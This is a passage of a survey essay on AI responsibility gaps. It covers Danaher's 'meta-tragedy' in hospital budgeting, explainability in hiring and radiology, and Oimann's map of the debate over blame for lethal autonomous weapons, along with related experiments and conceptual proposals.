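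A programmer may have to make exact a compromise that a judge could leave vague. Our hospital board might have to state how many hip replacements are worth one life, which would make its burden heavier. Danaher concedes that some systems have this effect, but he points out that designers can build one that gives a single answer without revealing how it weighed the claims, much as human judgement does. He thinks explainability is not always a virtue in tragic cases.

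### The "meta-tragedy"

The hospital therefore has to choose between a transparent system and an opaque one. A transparent system lets the kidney patients see and contest how much their lives counted, but it puts the burden of choice back on the board. If the system is opaque, the board is relieved of that burden, but the patients can't see how their lives were weighed. Either design sacrifices something of moral value, as does each of the three strategies for handling tragic choices, so choosing a strategy is itself a kind of tragic choice. Danaher calls this a "meta-tragedy" and accepts it because he promises only to reduce the burden.

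However, the opaque design is hard to reconcile with his own condition that the board should delegate only if it is confident that the system takes the trade-offs into account. The board could gain that confidence by testing the system on many imaginary budgets, but the results would show roughly how the system weighs lives against mobility, so the trade-off would no longer be hidden. If only the testers saw the results, the burden would move to them.

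### A gap or an excuse?

Danaher's final reply to Di Nucci weakens his own thesis. If nobody should be responsible for choosing hips over dialysis, a board that makes this choice carefully and honestly already has an excuse. Using a machine would only make that excuse easier to accept. It would not remove any deserved blame. There would not even be a gap under Himmelreich's test, because a human who did the same would not be responsible.

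Danaher partly anticipates this, since he hopes that machines will break the habit of blaming people for tragic choices. That could be a benefit, but reducing undeserved blame is not a reason to welcome the loss of responsibility. His argument is stronger for forward-looking responsibility. Even if nobody is to blame for the outcome, the board has a duty to consider the patients' claims and make the decision, and delegation might relieve it of that duty. But the kidney patients have good reason to preserve this duty, since they may accept that nobody wronged them and still want a person to explain why the money went elsewhere.

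Moral remainders raise a similar problem. If the hospital still owes the kidney patients something, delegating the decision to a machine leaves that obligation in place but removes the people who would have acknowledged it. If the remainder is only a feeling, as the fallback allows, a machine may relieve it. But that relief depends on not looking closely at the decision, which makes it very similar to illusionism.

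### A human who knows the reasons

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Mantel and colleagues want a human to make the final decision in most high-stakes cases. In their example, an automated hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, last because of her race and gender. They argue that someone should be responsible, both because a manager who risks blame has an incentive to be careful and because April should be able to resent a person who can admit the wrong and make amends.

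The system's developers often cannot fill this role, either because they could not foresee the error, which is Matthias's reason, or because they built the least biased system possible. Herbert, the human resources manager, is a better candidate if he makes the decision and the system only advises him. But he also has to meet the epistemic condition. If he trusts a biased recommendation from an accredited system, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her.

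Baum and colleagues therefore want the system to give Herbert its "motivating reasons", the information that actually led to its recommendation. If April's college and postcode counted heavily against her, he can suspect that they were proxies for her race. The reasons matter most when he and the system disagree. If he ranks April among the top three and the system does not, the system may be biased, or it may have detected that applicants like her soon leave for better jobs. Without its reasons, he can only guess. Neural networks seldom contain reasons that a person can read, so Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that approximates the network in similar cases. Herbert would then depend on how accurately the simpler model matched the network.

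The hospital board needs such reasons too. A recommendation to fund hips might reflect a tragic trade-off, or it might be a mistake caused by records that undercount kidney disease among poor patients. The board cannot tell which unless it knows what the system relied on. This is a strong argument against the opaque design. Danaher could reply that the human who makes the final decision is a convenient scapegoat, and Baum and colleagues do count it as an advantage that this person is easy to identify. They also allow some gaps to stay open, for example if self-driving cars prove much safer than human drivers and leave no time for a handover. They tolerate a gap when closing it would reduce safety too much, whereas Danaher also tolerates one to spare people distress.

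### Sharing the burden in medicine

In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) use Danaher's idea of responsibilisation to fill responsibility gaps. They imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has been wrong in such disagreements before, so he defers to the system and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

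The radiologist's choice was not tragic in Danaher's sense, because he was uncertain about a fact rather than torn between duties. Lang and colleagues extend responsibilisation to cover such cases. They also disagree with Di Nucci. The radiologist used the system to help him decide what to do, instead of handing over a task once he had decided, and they find it strange that this collaboration should leave him with all the blame.

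Lang and colleagues would divide responsibility among the people who chose to build and use the system. Its developers would try to anticipate errors and prevent them from recurring. The hospital and its doctors would explain recommendations to patients and make up for harm. None of these people is to blame for the death, but Lang and colleagues think it would be wrong of them to refuse this responsibility, since they knowingly accepted a system whose errors they could not explain. Lang and colleagues borrow the term "forced supererogation" from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen for a situation in which a person's only options are an especially praiseworthy act and a wrong for which she is not blameworthy.

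Sharing the burden is fairer than leaving it all to the radiologist, and an apology from him may help the family. But Lang and colleagues identify the gaps by applying "ought implies can" to duties that the opaque system may make impossible to fulfil, and volunteering for those duties does not make them possible. Like the developers of the spam filter, the radiologist can explain his own choice but not the machine's error.

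### Doing without blame

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, names Danaher as one of the few writers on gaps who do not take the value of moral responsibility for granted. Gogoshin goes much further and questions the whole practice of praise and blame, arguing that it can teach people to avoid censure instead of harm and that it requires amends from disadvantaged wrongdoers who may be unable to make them.

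The alternative comes from the philosopher Bruce Waller, who describes how Toyota once fired assembly-line workers for mistakes, so workers hid small faults, which grew into large ones. The company later welcomed reports of faults and looked for their causes in the production process, and quality improved greatly. Air traffic control made a similar change, and errors fell. Gogoshin wants the people with a legitimate stake in an AI system to agree to its use in advance, knowing its purpose and error rate, and to take charge of the consequences together.

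If this works, the hospital may not need a machine to protect its board from unfair blame. The public could stop blaming people for tragic choices, and the board could decide openly and explain itself to the patients. Its members might still feel guilty, which Danaher's machine could perhaps prevent. But the factory and control tower examples concern honest mistakes, so they offer little guidance about a board that knew what the kidney patients needed and ignored them. Those patients would have good reason to want more than an improved procedure.

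## Oimann's map of the dispute over autonomous weapons

Oimann examines whether anyone deserves blame when an autonomous weapon chooses its own target and bombs surrendering soldiers, although no human acted with intent or carelessness. The army can improve its procedures afterwards, but the dead soldiers' families will probably also want someone to blame. Oimann sorts the literature by three questions: whether responsibility gaps exist, whether they are a new moral problem, and whether anyone can close them.

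### The weapons

When Oimann wrote, states had not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Under the common definition, which she uses, a remotely piloted drone does not qualify because its operator picks each target. Israel's Iron Dome shoots down incoming rockets by itself, but people supervise it and can intervene. The Kargu-2 drone is a likelier candidate because, according to a UN panel, it may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya without a data link to its operator.

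Oimann thinks lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) cause alarm because they combine four features: they select their own targets, can be used offensively, target people, and learn from data. Older weapons have some of these features but seldom all four. The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, can kill people, but it guards a fixed zone and treats everything that enters as a target. A weapon used in a village, by contrast, would have to distinguish fighters from farmers, sometimes only by their behaviour.

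Oimann's account of the technology dates from 2022. In 2023 the states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement on LAWS in time for a 2026 review conference.

### Whose responsibility is missing?

Oimann traces the disagreement about whether gaps exist to three sources. The first is that people have different kinds of responsibility in mind. Most legal systems hold developers responsible for a machine that does not meet its specifications and users responsible for deploying a working machine unlawfully. LAWS blur this division because developers now make some of the targeting decisions that users once made.

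According to Oimann, those who believe in gaps use the term narrowly, to mean that nobody can attribute individual, moral, backward-looking responsibility for what LAWS bring about to their users. Users include operators, commanders and political authorities. On this definition, a manufacturer's responsibility for a faulty sensor does not close the gap, just as a rifle maker's responsibility for the rifle's safety does not settle who is responsible for firing it.

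Oimann says Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer (2017) miss this point. They argue that there is always someone to hold responsible, because somebody risked the harm or made at least a minimal causal contribution to it. Oimann replies that such arguments show who is responsible for designing the weapon, but not how anyone is responsible for using it. This objection fits Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini, whom she also mentions, because they point to computer scientists, engineers and organisations. It is less fair to Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, because a commander who launches an unpredictable weapon is a user and has also risked harm. Their argument therefore addresses use, though they may be wrong that risking harm is enough for blame.

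### Many hands

Oimann also thinks that people confuse responsibility gaps with the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a harm and it is unclear how to allocate responsibility among them. Suppose a missile hits a wedding after small oversights by an analyst, a software tester and a mission planner. Even if we knew exactly who did what, each oversight might be too slight to justify blaming anyone for the deaths. Oimann separates the two problems because a case of many hands still has a responsible agent, the group.

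This distinction is hard to reconcile with her narrow definition. If a gap is a lack of individual responsibility, then the wedding case contains one, whether or not the army as a whole is responsible. The distinction also requires that groups can be morally responsible, a question she sets aside as unnecessary for her purposes. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues the opposite, that the gap attributed to AI reduces to many hands and collective agency. That goes too far for Matthias's robot pet, because a single maker would have been just as unable to foresee the gallop. For a weapon that passes through hundreds of offices before it fires, the responsibility gap and the problem of many hands will usually arise together.

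### Tool or soldier

The remaining disagreement is over what LAWS resemble. Writers who deny the gap tend to compare them with ordinary weapons, whose decisions are merely delayed human decisions. The lawyer Marco Sassòli insists that a weapon is an object and a combatant is a subject, with nothing in between. Writers who accept the gap tend to compare LAWS with soldiers, because LAWS pursue a goal without rules that fix every step.

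Oimann thinks autonomous weapons and human soldiers differ less than they seem to. She cites Merel Ekelhof's study of how an F-16 attacks a military base with GPS-guided bombs. Other personnel plan the mission and validate the target before take-off. The pilot flies to the right area and enters the coordinates, a computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot releases it. The example shows how little some soldiers decide, but a person still chose the target, so it gives no reason to think that responsibility would disappear if there were no pilot.

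### Bridges and accidents

Some writers accept that gaps exist but deny that they are new. Patrick Taylor Smith points out that human soldiers also act in ways their commanders neither ordered nor anticipated. But a soldier who shoots a prisoner against orders is usually to blame for it, so the comparison works only where the soldier has an excuse.

Oimann also sets out a more ambitious argument from Simpson and Müller, who compare LAWS with bridges. A bridge must meet a required level of reliability, called its tolerance level. Suppose it must carry lorries of up to 30 tonnes and withstand any storm less severe than a once-in-a-century one. If it collapses under a 20-tonne lorry in ordinary rain, an engineer, contractor or inspector is responsible. If it collapses because a driver takes a 40-tonne lorry across, the driver is responsible. But if the storm of the century destroys it, the harm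 falls outside the required tolerance, and perhaps no one is responsible, because the authorities reasonably decided that protection against so rare a storm would cost too much. Simpson and Müller apply the same reasoning to LAWS. If everyone took the necessary precautions and the weapon still killed the wrong person, they consider the death an accident.

Oimann responds that Simpson and Müller's argument explains the responsibility gap away. But they set out to do that, so this response describes their argument without refuting it.

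A better objection is that tolerance works differently for a weapon than for a bridge. A bridge's limits concern weight and weather, which investigators can check after a collapse. A weapon's limit would more likely be an error rate, say one wrong target in a thousand. If such a weapon kills a farmer, his death could be an error within that limit or a sign that the weapon exceeds it, and investigators cannot tell which from a single death. Simpson and Müller's condition that nobody bear an unfair share of the risk is also harder to satisfy, because the farmer gains nothing from the weapon, whereas people who live near a bridge can use it.

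### Better records and advance acceptance

Oimann divides the proposals for closing the gap into four families, one of which relies on technology. If investigators could open the black box and trace every link between cause and effect, they would supposedly know whom to hold responsible. Dan Saxon even suggests that an autonomous drone's recordings could make it easier to establish individual criminal responsibility.

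Oimann objects that this mistakes a moral problem for a causal one. Leaving the details to subordinates loosens an officer's causal connection to the result but doesn't make him less responsible, so tightening the connection doesn't create responsibility. She is right about hard cases, where a complete record would show how the weapon mistook a farmer for a fighter and that nobody could have expected it. But without the record, nobody could tell that the case was hard, and a careless tester would have the same excuse as a careful one.

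Another family consists of practical arrangements, such as strict liability, under which a state or company compensates victims whether or not it was at fault. Two proposals published in *Philosophy & Technology* have people accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) suggest a kind of blank cheque, in which a person who understands the risks agrees to be responsible for whatever a military robot does. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard (2022) describe a "moral gambit", in which people who develop or deploy an autonomous weapon hope that nothing unforeseen will happen but accept responsibility if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard consider it permissible only for non-lethal weapons, so it does not fit well in a list of solutions for LAWS.

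Oimann thinks that such arrangements at best settle who pays and leave the victims' resentment unsatisfied. This is clearly true of strict liability. The blank cheque is harder to dismiss because a named general has offered to take the blame, but her offer doesn't make her deserve it. A guarantor can take over a friend's gambling debt without becoming guilty of the gambling. The general might be guilty of signing recklessly, but blaming her for that would be straightforward, because signing was her own act.

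### The retribution gap

Oimann's objection to liability schemes rests on Danaher's 2016 article *Robots, law and the retribution gap*. Danaher argued that people are "innate retributivists", who look for someone to punish when an agent causes harm. If a robot causes the harm and nobody deserves punishment, they have no proper target. He feared that people would turn on scapegoats, that manufacturers might steer blame towards the robots, and that trust in the law would suffer. As a retributivist, he also worried that opponents of retribution would exploit the situation.

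Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested whom people hold responsible, using a story based on Sparrow's example. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants then rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general on a scale from 1 to 7. The analysis covered 307 people (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany).

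The participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the robot less responsible than the human pilot, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The robot's average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale overall, though in Japan it did not differ significantly from the midpoint. Participants held the general more responsible when he had sent the robot, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations, but still less responsible than the human pilot. The average rating for the pilot, human or robot, and the general together did not differ significantly between the two versions.

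These results support Danaher's premise that people look for a culprit even when a machine did the killing, although Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility, not about a wish to punish. The results also complicate Oimann's argument, because if people are willing to blame the robot, their resentment does have a target. The danger is that it is the wrong target, which could benefit a reckless general.

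Resting the case on what people want has a further problem. Steven Kraaijeveld replied to Danaher that retributive intuitions cannot justify retributive blame. Oimann still holds that a thorough solution must allow retribution to put things right. In a hard case nobody is guilty, so no just arrangement could do this, and the failure is not specific to liability schemes.

### Machines and commanders

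The third family of proposals would hold the weapon itself responsible. The computer scientist Thomas Hellström, for instance, argues that the more autonomous power an agent has, the more responsibility it bears. Oimann accepts that LAWS are more than tools, but she refuses to treat them as moral agents because their original software and hardware limit what they can decide. This is a weak reason, since genes and upbringing limit people too. Sparrow gives a more persuasive reason, which is that nobody can punish a machine because it cannot suffer.

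The last family assigns responsibility to the humans who work with the machine. Nyholm compares a military robot to a child who gardens at a parent's request and under the parent's supervision. The legal counterpart is command responsibility, a doctrine under which a superior can be indirectly responsible for her subordinates' crimes. It looks promising for LAWS because a commander still decides where, when and against whom to use them.

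Oimann doubts that the analogy holds. A commander trains her soldiers, but other people largely determine how a weapon behaves. She also has to meet the epistemic condition, and it is difficult to say how much she ought to know about the weapon's software. Blaming her merely for her rank would be unjust. Some lawyers add that the doctrine of command responsibility requires a subordinate who commits a wrong, which a machine without consciousness cannot do. In *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps* (2023), Oimann examines how courts have interpreted the control that a superior must have, and whether a commander could have it over a weapon.

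Command responsibility also has a limit unrelated to machines. Oimann notes that most courts have treated it as liability for an omission, so it applies only to a commander who failed to do something she should have done. A careless commander is therefore an easy case. Johannes Himmelreich tries to extend responsibility further by arguing that a commander who cannot control a particular harm may still control the risk of it. This is a good reason to make her explain why she launched the weapon, but it is a reason to blame her only if the risk was too great.

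### Gaps in the map

Oimann discusses Tigard mainly as someone who would hold machines responsible, and she quotes his companion article on sanctions, so a reader would hardly learn that he denies the gap. She gives Danaher's case for welcoming gaps only a footnote because none of her three questions is whether a gap would be bad. The accident view is also hard to place because she introduces it under novelty, lists its defenders among those who think nobody can close the gap, and soon afterwards describes it as a way of solving the problem.

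The narrow definition has a larger effect because it counts a proposal as a solution only if it makes an individual user morally responsible for the outcome. Compensation is not moral responsibility, and neither a machine nor an army is an individual user, so several proposals fail whatever their details. Da Silva defines a gap more broadly, as a shortfall in responsibility, which allows for partial success. If a developer explained the error to the farmer's family and the state compensated them, the shortfall might shrink even though nobody was to blame. Oimann's definition still helps isolate the problem Matthias raised, but it makes other remedies look less valuable than they are.

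### Choosing a concept of responsibility

Himmelreich and Köhler (2022), in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, argue that the whole dispute depends on such choices of definition. They propose asking what people need the concept of responsibility for, instead of what "responsibility" really means. The best version of the concept is then the one that best serves those needs. They list six functions of the concept.

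| Function | What the concept helps people do |
|---|---|
| Ledger | Judge a person by her conduct |
| Answerability | Find out who must give reasons for what happened |
| Communication and education | Express and teach moral expectations |
| Desert | Treat people as they deserve |
| Incentive | Encourage care and deter harm |
| Compensation | Decide who makes up for the damage |

Himmelreich and Köhler illustrate this by comparing two versions of the concept. The first, which they find in Matthias and Sparrow, requires strong control over the outcome and so produces gaps. The second comes from Nyholm and requires only that a person supervise the machine, so someone is responsible even in hard cases. They argue that the second version serves all six functions at least as well as the first. For example, it makes sense to ask a supervisor for an explanation, and she can respond to blame by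 getting the machine changed.

Their argument is much weaker for desert. They imagine an adult who robs a bank with a child, and the child badly hurts a bystander. They also imagine someone pressing a button on a machine that does nothing except, occasionally, kill a person. The adult and the person who presses the button seem to deserve blame for harm they did not strongly control. But robbing a bank and pressing that button are both wrong, so neither example applies to a commander who took every reasonable precaution.

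Himmelreich and Köhler reply that the concept of desert may need revising as well. A society could revise it so that the careful commander counted as deserving blame. But she would still suffer for something she had no fair chance to prevent, which was Matthias's reason for not blaming her.

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, similarly considers the present concept of a gap defective and replaces it with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A control misalignment is a problem in how control is distributed, regardless of who is to blame.

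Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's earlier article, *Artificial agents* (2024), helps to explain the split. They deny that there are responsibility gaps in the traditional sense. In their view, some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame. In other cases, people overlook indirect blame, as when a drunk man cannot control what he does but could have stayed sober. They argue that the real danger is a machine with more causal control than moral control, which is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. One example would be a drone that can kill a man but cannot respond to his raised hands. They think people have a duty to close such "control gaps", for instance through human control or safety engineering.

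Unlike a search for culprits, this gives an army steps to take before it deploys the drone. If the army takes them all and the drone still kills someone who is surrendering, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks must conclude, as Simpson and Müller do, that the death was an accident.

### Being responsible and holding responsible

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), Oimann and Tollon trace the dispute to an older one about what makes a person responsible. Some philosophers think that facts about her, such as her control and knowledge, determine whether she is responsible, and that resentment is at best a guide to those facts. Others, often inspired by Strawson, think that practices of holding people responsible are more fundamental. One objection is that this view would make toddlers blameworthy if enough people started blaming them, but defenders reply that the blame must also be fitting.

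Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by the language they use. Sparrow and Himmelreich both start from capacities such as control, but Sparrow finds a gap, while Himmelreich finds enough control to avoid one. Tigard starts from practices and denies the gap. Oimann and Tollon group Danaher's 2016 article with Himmelreich's. This is doubtful because Kneer and Christen reconstruct Danaher's argument with the existence of responsibility gaps as a premise.

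Oimann and Tollon found nobody who starts from practices and accepts a gap, although Vallor and Vierkant come close with their vulnerability gap.

The classification explains why Sparrow and Tigard have so little to say to each other. Sparrow takes a commander's lack of control to show that she is not responsible, whereas Tigard would ask how people should adjust their practices. Oimann and Tollon suggest that Michael McKenna's conversational theory could help the two sides talk, because it prioritizes neither being responsible nor holding someone responsible.

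They also think the experiments on robot blame threaten Tigard's position most. If practices determine who is responsible, and many people blame robots, he has to consider whether those people are right. He could answer that the blame is unfitting because a robot cannot understand it, but then he would be appealing to a capacity the robot lacks, much as Sparrow does.
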